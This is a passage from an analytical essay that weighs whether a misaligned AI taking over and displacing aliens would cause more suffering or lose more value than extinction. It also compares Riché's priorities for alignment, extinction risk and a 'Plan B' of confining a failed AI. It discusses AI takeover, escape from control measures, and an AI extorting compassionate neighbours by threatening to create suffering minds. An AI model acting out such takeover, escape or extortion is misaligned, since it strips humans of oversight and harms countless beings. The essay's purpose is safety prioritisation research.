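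The alien settlers might instead have helped the animals. The philosopher David Pearce coined the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for the idea that humans could send probes to relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets. Caring aliens could do the same, perhaps by lowering birthrates. Using a standard model of competing species, Ng found that animals could have fewer young without their populations settling at a lower level, so fewer would die early. He thought this would require huge scientific advances on Earth, but a civilization that had crossed between galaxies might have made them. Such a rescue would remove much of the suffering and let the surviving animals enjoy their lives, whereas an AI that displaced these aliens and wiped out the animals would end the enjoyment along with the suffering.

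It is hard to say how many aliens would bother to end biospheres. Tomasik doubts that humans would. He says environmentalists would want to leave alien habitats alone, and others wouldn't want to spend the energy unless they also planned to mine the planets. Some people favour helping wild animals on Earth, but their views are unusual in the only civilization we can observe. Groff and Ng mention the economist Tyler Cowen, who supports modest limits on predators, and the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who argues that people should hope for the gradual extinction of predatory species.

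Settlers might also add to the suffering through directed panspermia, the deliberate spreading of life to lifeless planets. Soryl and Sandberg (2025) say in *To seed or not to seed* that ethical theories which value life itself support the practice, but that it could create astronomical amounts of suffering if sentient animals evolved. In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg contrasts such theories with welfarism, which judges by happiness and suffering. On that view, it is better to leave a planet lifeless if natural evolution produces more suffering than happiness. He leaves open which view is right. Tomasik points out that scattering small capsules of microbes is easier than running a rescue, and that more planets could probably support life than already have it.

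If 10 of 100 habitable planets have animals, rescuers could relieve the suffering on those 10, while seeders could eventually create animals on as many as 90 more. Rescuers would have to be nine times as common as seeders for the two effects to cancel. Displacing rescuers would leave some suffering unrelieved, but displacing seeders could prevent more. However, advanced civilizations may have little interest in seeding. Tomasik suggests that digital minds would not need living planets, and most settlers might neither rescue animals nor spread them.

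### How little of a star a biosphere uses

A biosphere's energy supply limits how much suffering it can contain, and planets catch very little starlight. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. This share is Earth's radius (about 6,370 kilometres) squared, divided by four times the square of its distance from the Sun (about 150 million kilometres). An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors could use nearly all the rest of that output.

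Suppose the AI ran minds that suffered as much per unit of energy as Earth's biosphere does per unit of sunlight reaching the planet. The AI would match the biosphere's suffering by giving these minds one part in 2.2 billion of the star's output. Even if they suffered only a thousandth as much for the same energy, one part in 2.2 million would be enough.

These figures may make the AI look better than it should, because animals live on only a small part of the sunlight that reaches their planet. If they use one ten-thousandth of it, minds that suffered as much per unit of energy as animals do would need only one part in 22 trillion of the star's output to match the animals' total suffering.

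The AI would also take many stars that have no animals around them. If one star in a million has a planet with animals, the AI gets the output of a million stars for each biosphere it ends. In the first example, the share that would cancel the benefit then falls to about one part in 2 quadrillion. Even if every planet within reach held suffering animals and settlers from Earth were committed to helping them, Tomasik would likewise expect colonization to increase total suffering, because it would power so many more minds.

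The AI might create no suffering minds, in which case ending biospheres would still reduce suffering. But running suffering minds on such a small share of its energy could cancel that benefit, so nobody could be confident of it. The same is true of alien settlers, who could also use whole stars. So where aliens would otherwise have taken the space, what happens to wild animals probably matters much less than what the AI or the aliens would do with the stars.

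### Rights and moral uncertainty

Believers in animal rights have long been asked whether people must save prey from predators. Groff and Ng describe replies that range from a principle of non-intervention to a duty to help only in dire cases. None of these replies permits killing every animal on a planet on the grounds that many would have died young. The objection to killing is stronger still if the planet has a young civilization, whose members could say whether they wanted to live. It is much weaker against using a planet that has only microbes, unless microbes or natural processes matter in themselves.

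Moral uncertainty counts against destruction in either case, because destruction is irreversible. Someone who is 60 percent sure that a biosphere does more harm than good must accept a 40 percent chance that ending it would be a terrible mistake. Waiting would do little harm by comparison. If the biosphere would last another billion years, a thousand years of study would take only a millionth of that time. Sandberg thinks it may be wise to wait for better answers before spreading life, although humanity can't wait too long. The same caution applies to ending life, and a misaligned AI would have no reason to exercise it for anyone's sake.

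Ng favoured extreme caution about anything that might disturb Earth's biosphere, even when he believed that suffering predominated in nature. *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* likewise argues that people who still accept the Buddhist Premise have strong reasons to avoid large interventions, such as campaigning to destroy the rainforest, because the effects would be irreversible and hard to predict, and because there are good norms against acting alone on such matters.

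These objections are mainly about what people may do. They don't change how much suffering would end if an AI dismantled a planet, and a negative utilitarian can accept them all as practical advice and still think the universe would contain less misery afterwards.

### Cooperation with people who want to settle space

Tomasik estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that space colonization by humans or their successors would cause more suffering than it prevents, leaving aside the effects of compromise. He still advises people who want to reduce suffering not to oppose colonization. He argues that they should let others pursue their hopes for space and ask for stronger safeguards against suffering in return.

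His main reason is that opposition would probably fail. Someone will keep developing the technology, and those who do will eventually hold most of the power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that resistance has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing all future suffering, while cooperation has a 1 in 10 chance of reducing it by a tenth. Cooperation then prevents ten times as much suffering on average. A compromise might include promises not to spread wild animals to other planets or run simulations full of suffering minds. On a smaller scale, the two sides could stop funding campaigns that cancel each other out and pay for something they both want.

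Tomasik also compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other in any single round, but both do better over many rounds if they cooperate. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, the most successful strategies were never the first to betray. Tomasik concludes that suffering reducers should start by cooperating and push back only if the other side ignores their concerns. He also worries that most people, who already want less suffering, might stop listening if they came to associate the cause with attacks on everything else they value.

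This advice is strategic, so it would be somewhat weaker if suffering reducers could achieve their goals without anyone else's help. They could not expect to do that through a misaligned AI. People who helped one take over, in the hope that it would eliminate animals on other planets, would betray nearly everyone they might have bargained with. They would also give control to a system without any assurance about how it would affect suffering, and nobody could correct it if it began to create more.

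## Whether alien civilizations or the AI would cause more suffering

Wild animals use so little of a star's energy that someone trying to reduce suffering should care mostly about the minds that settlers would create with the rest. If aliens would eventually have reached only two-thirds of the galaxies the AI takes, any suffering the AI causes in the other third is additional. For someone who counts only suffering, the AI is then better than open extinction only if it causes less than two-thirds as much suffering per galaxy as the aliens would have.

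### Reading Soares's odds for suffering

Soares estimates about a 5 percent chance that an alien future would be worse than an empty universe, and about a 0 percent chance that a misaligned AI's future would be. Someone who mainly wants to avoid suffering might therefore prefer the AI.

But Soares sorted futures by their overall value, and a future can be good overall while containing vast suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) describes a hypothetical event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. Only one being in ten billion would be unhappy, so Soares could still call this future a utopia. Yet there would be more than a million billion unhappy beings for every person alive today. His Meh futures might contain even more suffering, since a civilization with equal amounts of agony and joy would count as Conscious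 Meh.

Soares's odds are some evidence that the AI would cause less suffering. By those odds, an alien future has up to a 73 percent chance of containing a lot of conscious experience, compared with 10 percent for an AI future. If conscious futures all contain similar amounts of experience, aliens would produce up to five times as much as the AI on average, even though they would leave a third of the region empty. The AI's minds might have to be five times as miserable to match the aliens' total suffering.

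However, this leaves out the other 90 percent of the AI futures, which Soares calls Unconscious Meh. That category allows a little conscious experience, and even a small fraction of the experience that millions of galaxies could support may be an enormous amount. If it were all suffering, the future would be worse than empty space and, strictly speaking, would belong in Weak Dystopia. The odds are therefore no more reliable than Soares's guess about whether the AI's machinery would suffer.

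### Workers and experiments

An AI might create minds because they are useful. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2016 essay mentions robot workers and supercomputers that simulate the history of Earth. It argues that an AI with no concern for suffering would create suffering minds if doing so helped its goals even slightly.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* suggests that the AI's robot workers might feel something like fear and stress, because a robot that builds factories on unfamiliar planets has to avoid danger and notice when things go wrong. The AI could switch off the fear when it needed a robot to sacrifice itself. But a robot devoted to the AI's goals might still find its own destruction distressing, because it could no longer serve them.

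There may not be many of these robots, though. Once a paperclip factory is running, simple machines could repeat the same steps with few accidents and no hunger. The AI would still need some intelligent supervisors, and perhaps a few planets' worth of computing power for research and defence. Aliens who wanted rich, varied lives would need to keep far more minds running, and might need more workers to support them. So although the AI is more likely to build workers that suffer, aliens may build more workers. The AI would lose this advantage if its goal required complex computation forever.

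Research may be a larger source of suffering. Tomasik suggests that a superintelligence might simulate evolution on a great many planets to find out what kinds of aliens exist. Most of the simulated animals would die soon after birth, and if they were conscious, their deaths would be painful. An AI that had kept real aliens out of its territory might therefore simulate similar aliens, along with the animals that came before them.

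Computing power limits how much suffering an AI could cause by running experiments in simulation. Simulating a planet's physics exactly would probably take a computer at least as large as the planet, so an AI with a billion planets could run at most about a billion such simulations at once. But it could model rocks and weather roughly and save the detail for living things, which might allow many more simulations. Aliens would do research too, but some would probably restrict painful experiments, as people have begun to do with animals. The AI therefore seems more likely than the aliens to cause suffering in experiments.

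None of these possibilities has to be likely on its own. If there were ten independent ways for an AI to benefit from minds that suffer, each with a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 40 percent. The same processes might also produce happy minds by accident, though a negative utilitarian would not count them.

### Cruelty, entertainment and new animals

Aliens are more likely than the AI to be deliberately cruel. Evolved creatures can hate their rivals or enjoy hurting them, but an AI whose goal is to make titanium cubes gains nothing from another being's pain.

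Cruelty could matter even if it were rare, because a mind designed to suffer might suffer far more per unit of energy than a worker. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, illustrate this with the human body, which spends about 20 percent of its energy on the brain and only a small part of that on its most intense experiences. Suppose a mind designed to suffer did so 10,000 times as much per unit of energy as an unhappy worker. A cruel faction with one galaxy in 10,000 could then cause as much suffering as unhappy workers would experience if they filled all the other galaxies.

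Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect powerful agents to create many more minds to feel bliss than to feel agony, since few people value suffering for its own sake. The majority can also restrain those who do. If 5 percent of a society wanted to torment a powerless group and 95 percent objected, laws would probably stop most of the 5 percent. This is reassuring if happiness can make up for suffering, but a negative utilitarian would still worry about any faction that escaped the law.

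Aliens could also cause suffering without wanting to. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* points out that technology on Earth has enabled massive increases in suffering while plausibly improving the average human's life. Wealthy aliens might fill virtual worlds with conscious characters and let them die in games. Tomasik thinks humans would tend to simulate minds like their own, which are more likely to be conscious than the minds that random aliens would simulate. An evolved species with feelings might also tend to simulate minds like its own, whereas most AIs would have little use for games.

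Evolved aliens also pose most of the risk of spreading animals to new planets, since they might value living things or want a familiar landscape. A misaligned AI would have little reason to do this except as an experiment.

On the other hand, aliens who controlled their own superintelligence could use it to prevent suffering. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that the risk of vast suffering is about as severe and probable as the risk of extinction, and that preventing such suffering would serve many value systems. A misaligned AI would be equally able to prevent suffering but might have no reason to.

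### A tally of guesses

The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay on AI and suffering gives two rough numbers for each source of suffering, the first for a misaligned AI and the second for an AI guided by human values. The essay describes the numbers as made up. They are in arbitrary units, and negative numbers mean suffering.

| Source | Misaligned AI | AI guided by human values |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and internal processes | −20 | −30 |
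| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | no figure |
| Simulations run for their own sake | no figure | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | no figure | −15 |
| Wild animals, preserved or simulated | no figure | −3.2 |
| Discoveries that allow more physics to exist, such as a larger universe | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | no figure | +50 |
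| **Total** | **−210** | **−228.2** |

If evolved aliens would cause about as much suffering as humans, the AI would cause 92 percent as much per galaxy as the aliens. That is well above two-thirds, so the AI would be worse than open extinction. But this result depends on the most speculative rows, the last two before the total, which concern discoveries that nobody has made. Without them, the AI would cause only 53 percent as much suffering as evolved aliens, and it would be better than open extinction.

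The result could also change if the AI wanted to eliminate something, such as cancer, because it might then prefer a smaller universe to a larger one. For such an AI, the essay suggests replacing −100 with about +50, which would bring the total to −60. The essay's guess is that AIs with such goals are less common than those that want more of something.

### Whether settlers from Earth would be more humane

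Tomasik expects a random alien species to be less compassionate than humans, partly because humans seem much more empathetic than the average animal on Earth. He thinks this is probably in part because humans care for their young and trade with one another, but he admits that some of these influences would have shaped any technological species.

Suppose human settlers would cause half as much suffering as aliens, −0.5 units instead of −1. If humans don't settle the region, aliens might, so human settlement causes less suffering on average if the chance of aliens coming is above 50 percent.

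Tomasik points out that humans may not control settlement from Earth. A misaligned AI could replace them, or competition could change their values beyond recognition. If there is a 50 percent chance that one of these happens, and the result is −1 unit, the expected result of settlement from Earth is −0.75. For that settlement to reduce expected suffering, the chance of aliens coming would have to exceed 75 percent, and he finds it hard to be that confident.

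Aliens could also lose control of their AI. If they are as likely to do so as humans, and a runaway AI would cause no suffering, settlement from Earth is better when the chance of aliens coming is above 50 percent. This threshold rises to 75 percent if the AI would cause 1 unit of suffering and to about 95 percent if it would cause 10. It rises because settlement from Earth always carries the risk of a runaway AI, while the aliens' risk matters only if they come.

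To apply this to displacement, we have to assume humans have already lost control. If every settler causes the same suffering per galaxy, the AI is worse than open extinction because it fills more space than aliens would have. To be better, it has to cause less suffering per galaxy than evolved aliens, and how much less depends on how often aliens lose their galaxies to their own AIs.

On Soares's figures, alien-built misaligned AIs would hold three-eighths of alien territory. Let evolved aliens cause 1 unit of suffering per galaxy and any misaligned AI cause *h* units. For each galaxy the AI from Earth takes, open extinction would have led on average to

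2/3 × (5/8 × 1 + 3/8 × *h*) = 5/12 + *h*/4

units. The AI causes less than this only if *h* is below 5/9. If every alien species lost control, the AI from Earth could never cause less suffering, because it would do the same things in more space.

### The case that other settlers would be worse

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that settlement by anyone other than humans would probably be worse than human settlement, whether human settlement would be good or bad. They judge by the values people would hold after ideal reflection, and think those values depend partly on human culture and the human brain. Several readers of an early draft disagreed because they expected their own considered values not to depend on being human.

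The argument matters most to people who think human settlement would do more harm than good. Suppose it would produce 40 units of value and 60 of disvalue, for a net of −20. If nobody else would come, extinction is better by 20 units. Now suppose aliens have a 30 percent chance of coming and would produce 25 units of value and 75 of disvalue, for a net of −50. Extinction is then worth −15 on average, which is still 5 units better than human settlement. A pessimist should therefore regard human survival as less harmful than it first seemed.

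They add in a footnote that alien goals may be so unrelated to ours that alien settlement looks nearly neutral. If the aliens produced only 10 units of value and 30 of disvalue, extinction would be worth −6, and the adjustment would be much smaller.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also consider a misaligned AI that destroys humanity and settles space. It might create many digital minds as tools and would probably not care how they felt. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think settlement guided by human values would be better on nearly all moral views. That argument ranks the AI below humans. Aliens also lack human values, so it gives no reason to rank them above the AI unless evolution brings their values closer to ours than the AI's are.

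*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Phil Torres's case against settling space, similarly argues that people who fear vast suffering should not leave space to aliens, since nothing guarantees that aliens would inflict less suffering than humans. Aliens would not necessarily inflict more, either, so anyone trying to reduce suffering has to estimate how much each would inflict.

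### DiGiovanni's critique

Anthony DiGiovanni replied to Brauner and Grosse-Holz in 2021. He argued that if human settlement would be bad, human survival is better than extinction only if other settlers would be bad enough to outweigh the chance that none come. If that region had a 30 percent chance of being settled by others, they would have to be more than 3.3 times as bad as humans. The aliens in the example above are only 2.5 times as bad. Later settlers would also reach less of the region, so they would have to be even worse to meet this condition.

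He doubted that the evidence supports a difference that large. If impartial concern for others grows out of cooperation and reflection, many species could acquire it and might care about reducing suffering roughly as much as humans do, but they might not if it comes from unusual features of human culture. He also thought, very tentatively, that misaligned AIs could plausibly cause slightly less suffering than humans.

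DiGiovanni also questioned whether a civilization with goals unrelated to ours would be roughly neutral. A good future may require many things to go right at once, but intense pain is bad on its own. A settler pursuing an unrelated goal is therefore more likely to accidentally produce something terrible than something wonderful. This problem applies to aliens too, but it seems worse for the AI, since aliens with feelings would at least try to make their own lives go well.

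Another disagreement was about how much settlers would try to help. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggested that future agents might discover existing suffering elsewhere and relieve it. They guessed that these agents would devote 40 times as much effort to goals we would endorse as to goals directly opposed to them. Combined with their other guesses, this meant future agents would prevent twice as much suffering as they caused. The break-even ratio is about 20 to 1. DiGiovanni thought 10 to 1 was the highest ratio he could justify, and at that ratio they would cause more suffering than they prevented. He also worried that settlers might create more life and think they were helping, even if some of that life was miserable.

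Selection for expansion could make such aliens common. A commenter on the critique suggested that species that want more life regardless of its quality would settle more space than species that first ask whether the lives will be good. DiGiovanni found this reasonable, but replied that evolution may not be able to produce creatures so single-minded. If the commenter is right, the aliens that an AI displaces would, on average, cause more suffering than a randomly chosen species.

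### An AI that is almost aligned

So far, the comparison has mostly treated the AI's goals as unrelated to ours, but developers might come close to giving an AI human values and still fail. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay on AI and suffering describes a scenario in which designers want an AI to create vast numbers of happy simulated people. The AI leaves out some details to save computing power, and the people develop mental disorders or go mad in surroundings that don't suit them. Nobody can correct the mistake because humans no longer control the AI.

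An AI that wanted only paperclips would almost never simulate suffering people, since it would have no reason to simulate people. An AI under human control would also be less dangerous, because people would probably notice the suffering and stop it. The risk may be greatest when developers know enough to give an AI goals close to human values but not enough to keep control of it.

Some human values could be dangerous even if an AI learned them accurately. In Victorian London, people opposed giving women anaesthetics in childbirth partly because the drugs might cause improper dreams. An AI that gave too much weight to such old rules could allow great suffering for the sake of something most people no longer care about. An AI might also learn the human desire to punish enemies.

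Training on human writing may help by leaving an unaligned AI with some of our preferences, as Barnett expects, but it could also lead the AI to create badly made copies of people, which an AI with no interest in people would have no reason to do. The more someone believes that human writing will shape an AI's goals, the more seriously they should take this danger.

Aliens could make the same mistake with their own AIs. Suppose one misaligned AI in ten is almost aligned, meaning close enough to its makers' values to create suffering copies of them. An AI from Earth that has escaped control would then have a 10 percent chance of being almost aligned. Suppose also that after open extinction, aliens would recover two-thirds of the region, and three-eighths of that would go to misaligned AIs they built. Almost-aligned AIs would then hold about 2.5 percent of the region. Under these assumptions,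 an almost-aligned AI is four times as likely to control any given galaxy if the AI from Earth takes the region as it is after open extinction.

### Wars and threats

Torres argues that settling space would split a civilization into many species with different cultures, perpetually in conflict with one another. An alien species could split this way, but a single AI that kept its goals fixed would not, so wars within a civilization are more likely among aliens.

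The reply to Torres gives several reasons to expect few wars, besides the advantage defenders have over such distances. Defenders could destroy their own resources before an attacker arrived. An attacker seeking energy could usually find undefended stars elsewhere. And a group that wanted to spread an ideology could send it by radio, using far fewer resources than it would need to send warships.

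Preparing for war could cause suffering even if nobody fought. Tomasik suggests that AIs might plan by simulating many possible battles in detail. If the simulated combatants were conscious, vast numbers of them could be tormented and killed. An AI that expected to meet aliens would have a reason to run such simulations, and so would the aliens.

Contact with aliens could also make the AI less predictable. Caspar Oesterheld, whom Tomasik mentions, has suggested that competition might force an AI to build more powerful successors before it could check that they shared its goals. An AI with harmless goals might therefore build successors with harmful ones.

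Threats may be more dangerous than war, because they don't require crossing a border. Suppose a neighbouring civilization cares about suffering everywhere, and the AI cares only about paperclips. The AI could threaten to create billions of minds in agony unless the neighbour gave up some galaxies. The neighbour could not make the same threat, since the AI would not care. The Center on Long-Term Risk warned in a 2016 essay that a side indifferent to suffering could use such threats to extort a compassionate one.

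The AI is the side more likely to make this threat, but displacement can make such a mismatch either more or less common. In a simple model, every alien civilization is either compassionate or run by an indifferent AI. If indifferent AIs control three-eighths of them, two neighbours chosen at random have a 47 percent chance of being mismatched. When one neighbour is the AI from Earth, the chance rises to 63 percent. But if indifferent AIs control nine-tenths of civilizations, the chance falls from 18 to 10 percent, because the AI from Earth would rarely have a compassionate neighbour to threaten.

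Compassion could therefore make a civilization more vulnerable. One commenter on DiGiovanni's critique thought a universe of aliens indifferent to welfare might contain less suffering than one in which compassionate beings built AIs that then came into conflict. That seems possible, but compassionate aliens would also prevent much of the suffering in their own territory, and they might deter threats by reliably refusing to give in. Refusing would not deter the AI if it had already committed to carrying out the threat, or if it did not believe the aliens would refuse.

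The two sides could also make a deal that reduced suffering. An AI might need almost no extra resources to run its factories without conscious workers, and compassionate aliens might offer it something in exchange for doing so. But the AI would then have a reason to build more conscious workers before the next negotiation.

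## How much worse the AI would be, and what that implies for priorities

People who accept that displacement is a harm can still disagree about whether it makes the AI slightly worse than a pandemic or several times worse. The answer depends on quantities nobody can measure, but combining them in one calculation makes it clearer which disagreements matter.

### The calculation

This comparison covers only the region that settlers from Earth could take. Let a unit of its resources be worth 1 in a good human future and 0 if nobody uses it. Let *a* be its average value if aliens use it, and *m* if the misaligned AI does. After open extinction, aliens recover a share *q* of the region, so the average unit is worth *qa*. If an AI takes the whole region and keeps it, the average unit is worth *m*.

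Compared with a good human future, extinction loses 1 − *qa* and the AI loses 1 − *m*. The AI's extra harm is the difference, *qa* − *m*. The ratio of the AI's loss to extinction's loss is

(1 − *m*) / (1 − *qa*).

If the ratio is 3, removing one percentage point of AI risk does as much good as removing three points of extinction risk.

The AI might also fail to spread, or fail to keep aliens out. Let *e* be the chance that it succeeds at both, and suppose that otherwise aliens recover as much as they would after a pandemic. The ratio is then

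1 + *e*(*qa* − *m*) / (1 − *qa*).

The table gives results for *q* = 0.7 and *m* = 0, which means that aliens would recover 70 percent of the region and the AI's future is worth nothing.

| Value of alien settlement (*a*) | Loss from extinction | Ratio if the AI certainly expands and excludes aliens | Ratio if there is a 50 percent chance that it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
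| 0.1 | 0.93 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| −0.5 | 1.35 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

A commenter on the EA Forum post on alien colonization used the 3.3 to estimate that preventing the AI is "~3x" as good as preventing extinction. The commenter took Finnveden's figure for the recovered share and assumed that alien settlement is as good as human settlement and the AI's is as good as empty space. Valuing aliens less or giving the AI's future some positive value lowers the estimate. The 3.3 becomes 2.7 if *m* is 0.2, and 5 if *m* is −0.5. The commenter also noted that the ratio stays the same if aliens have already taken 95 percent of the reachable universe by the time anyone from Earth arrives, because that lowers the stakes of both catastrophes by the same proportion.

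The ratio is far above 1 only if aliens would recover most of the region and use it nearly as well as humans would. With Riché's recovered share of 84 percent and *a* = 1, the ratio is 6.3. Someone who shares Soares's intuition that value falls by a large factor from humans to aliens might put *a* at 0.01, which would make the AI less than 1 percent worse than the pandemic. The ratio is also close to 1 for someone who doesn't count copies and thinks there is a good chance that Earth is alone, since *q* could then be about 4 percent.

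People who are unsure about *a* should average the losses before dividing. If *a* is equally likely to be 1 or 0, the average loss from extinction is 0.65, so the ratio is 1.5. Averaging the two ratios, 3.3 and 1, would give 2.2, which is too high because the larger ratio comes from the case where extinction does less damage.

### What the formula leaves out

If the aliens' late arrival wastes a tenth of what they would otherwise have achieved, *qa* falls from 0.7 to 0.63 and the ratio from 3.3 to 2.7.

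The formula also leaves out the deaths of everyone now alive, which both catastrophes would cause. Counting them adds the same loss to both catastrophes and brings the ratio closer to 1. If those deaths are as bad as losing an entire good future in space, the losses are 2 and 1.3, and the ratio is about 1.5. If only people alive today matter, the ratio is exactly 1.

The deaths of aliens count only against the AI. On a total view, they add little to the case against it, because the AI would find few young civilizations. But someone with a person-affecting view might put *a* near 0 and still think the AI would be much worse, if it would find any aliens to kill.

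Less obviously, the calculation also omits the possibility that humanity avoids a pandemic but still has a bad future, perhaps by building a misaligned AI a decade later. Suppose the future is worth 0.8 on average if humanity survives, and the same is true of alien civilizations, which face similar dangers. Extinction then reduces expected value by 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.24. Turning an AI catastrophe into a good future still gains 1, so the ratio is about 4.2 instead of 3.3. Pessimism about humanity therefore strengthens the case for working on alignment, as long as it extends to aliens too.

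### Less weight on extinction and more on alignment

If the AI's future is worth nothing, the loss from its takeover is 1 whether or not aliens exist. Aliens raise the ratio by making extinction less bad, so the argument is mainly a reason to worry less about pandemics. Anyone dividing a fixed budget should still move some of it towards reducing AI risk. But the argument doesn't show that AI takeover is worse than people thought when they compared it with a good human future.

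Tabarrok (2022), in *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, argued that people who care about nonhuman animals and don't discount the future much should radically change their views on existential risk if someone discovers alien life. Riché (2025), in *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, makes an estimate that doesn't depend on such a discovery. He multiplies a recovered share of 84 percent by a guess that aliens would produce 90 percent as much value per unit of resources as humans, which gives about 75 percent. He concludes that preventing extinction is worth only about a quarter of its usual value to someone who cares impartially about the long-term future.

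The 90 percent estimate is the weak part of this calculation. Riché's 80 percent confidence interval for it runs from 25 to 200 percent. At the low end, preventing extinction keeps 79 percent of its usual value. At the high end, aliens would use the space so much better than humans that human settlement would be a loss.

In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill said the presence of aliens had for some time been one of his reasons for favouring work on improving the future over preventing total extinction. He asked whether their presence would reduce the value of preventing extinction by more than a factor of ten. Riché thought it would not, unless another intelligent species would soon evolve on Earth or intelligent life turns out to be much more common than expected, perhaps because it can arise around red dwarfs.

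The ratio compares equal reductions in risk, but equal spending might not produce equal reductions. If a million dollars reduces the risk of extinction from a pandemic four times as much as it reduces the risk of AI takeover, preventing pandemics is still the better choice at a ratio of 3.3. People also have reasons to prevent pandemics that don't depend on what happens to other galaxies. MacAskill estimated that if the US government valued lives in a catastrophe as it does in ordinary safety decisions, at around $10 million each, a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of a catastrophe that killed all Americans would be worth over $1 trillion. Other participants doubted that a figure designed for small risks applies to a catastrophe on that scale, but stopping a disease that could kill everyone would clearly be worth a lot whether or not the figure applies.

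MacAskill argued that society would probably start spending on such dangers as they became obvious, but he did not expect it ever to spend much on making a misaligned AI produce a somewhat better future even if the AI kills everyone. Hardly anyone works on this second problem now, so the first efforts might achieve more than further work on a problem that already has support.

Definitions of extinction can also obscure the displacement of aliens. The symposium debated the extinction of all intelligent life that originates on Earth. MacAskill pointed out that an AI that kills every human and founds its own civilization doesn't cause extinction in this sense. By that standard, a takeover looks like a partial success if the AI spreads and a total failure if the AI breaks down. If aliens would use the space better than the AI, that ranking should be reversed.

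### Riché's four interventions

Riché compares four idealized kinds of work to show how aliens might change priorities.

- Reducing extinction risks, such as nuclear and biological weapons.
- Keeping a misaligned AI from settling space. He calls this "Plan B".
- Raising the chance that settlers from Earth are aligned, without changing the chance that there are any settlers.
- Splitting effort equally between survival and alignment, which is what he thinks AI safety work mostly does now.

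In Riché's optimistic scenario, humanity has a 50 percent chance of aligning its AI, and in his pessimistic one, a 1 percent chance. In both, humanity always settles space if its AI is aligned, and a misaligned AI has a 50 percent chance of doing so. He assumes that the same effort multiplies the odds of any outcome by the same factor, so work that could raise one probability from 50 to 60 percent could raise another from 1 to about 1.5 percent.

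The table gives the value of each kind of work as a percentage of the most valuable kind in the same scenario. "Counting aliens" means assuming that aliens would make up for 75 percent of the value lost if nobody from Earth settled space.

| Kind of work | Optimistic, ignoring aliens | Optimistic, counting aliens | Pessimistic, ignoring aliens | Pessimistic, counting aliens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
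| Reducing extinction risks | 56 | 14 | 26 | 6 |
| Keeping a misaligned AI from settling space | 0 | 56 | 0 | 19 |
| Alignment of settlers from Earth | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Equal split between survival and alignment | 78 | 57 | 63 | 53 |

Alignment comes first in every column. Counting aliens lifts Plan B from worthless to well ahead of reducing extinction risks.

These figures don't account for how likely each kind of work is to matter. Plan B helps only if alignment fails, and aligning the settlers helps only if there are settlers. If we weight the figures by those chances, Plan B is worth 37.5 percent as much as alignment in both scenarios. Reducing extinction risks is worth 19 percent as much as alignment in the optimistic scenario and 13 percent in the pessimistic one. The order stays the same, but the gap between Plan B and reducing extinction risks shrinks in the optimistic scenario.

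A more serious problem is the assumption that all four kinds of work are equally easy. Researchers have studied alignment for years and know many ways to reduce the spread of disease, but nobody has tested a method for confining an AI that has already defeated its makers. If effort on Plan B shifted the odds only a tenth as much as the same effort on alignment, it would be worth less than 4 percent as much.

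The estimates also depend on two disputed questions, how large the recovered share is (including whether to count copies) and whether humanity is typical. Tyler John's objection that people can influence what humans do but not what aliens do is weaker here, because three of the four interventions aim to influence what comes from Earth.

Plan B is most valuable to someone who thinks humans are unusually bad at alignment. In the pessimistic scenario, aliens are nearly as likely to fail as humans, so leaving space to them does little good. In Riché's model, Plan B is several times as valuable as alignment if humans have a 1 percent chance of aligning AI but an alien galaxy is worth 0.3 on average.

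### Keeping a failed AI from spreading

Developers could try to train AIs, as a fail-safe against expansion, to care little about the distant future or their own survival, or to prefer actions with small effects. Such an AI might still do terrible things on Earth, but it would have less reason to send probes to other galaxies. Riché suggests always training an AI first towards the values its developers would want it to have if it escaped control. If alignment succeeds and the AI accepts correction, the developers can replace those values later.

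The replacement matters because a restraint that nobody could remove would also confine a good civilization. If aliens are as good as humans, confining a misaligned AI gains 0.7 per unit of resources, while confining a good human future loses 0.3. If aliens are only a tenth as good, the gain falls to 0.07 and the loss rises to 0.93. In that case, a fail-safe with even a slight chance of staying in place after alignment succeeds might not be worth having.

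A fail-safe has to work in the very systems whose training went wrong, and Finnveden makes the same point about training AIs to be nice. Suppose 80 percent of advanced systems acquire the fail-safe and each has a 1 percent chance of taking over, while each of the others has a 20 percent chance. For every hundred systems, those with the fail-safe would cause an average of 0.8 takeovers and those without it would cause 4, so the fail-safe would be present in only one takeover out of six. The main benefit of training AIs to have the fail-safe would be fewer takeovers, and confinement would be a smaller benefit.

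Some safety work could in principle make an AI from Earth more likely to displace aliens. The earliest dangerous AIs may be strong enough to kill everyone but too weak to survive afterwards. Methods for controlling them would save humanity at that stage, but a stronger AI could escape later and would be better able to spread. Riché thinks it pretty unlikely that this makes these methods harmful overall. He also notes that people could use controlled AIs for alignment research, and that catching one trying to escape could serve as a warning. Valuing these methods less because of the risk to aliens would also mean giving up a chance to save everyone alive for the sake of aliens who may not exist.

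### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

So far, alien settlement has counted only if aliens would build something we value. Evidential cooperation in large worlds does not require that. It treats our choice as evidence about what similar reasoners far away will choose. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) introduced the idea. It starts from the view that someone playing a prisoner's dilemma against a sufficiently similar opponent should cooperate, because their cooperation is evidence that the opponent will too. The universe is probably much larger than the part we can see, so it may contain many agents who reason as we do. The argument does not require contact with them.

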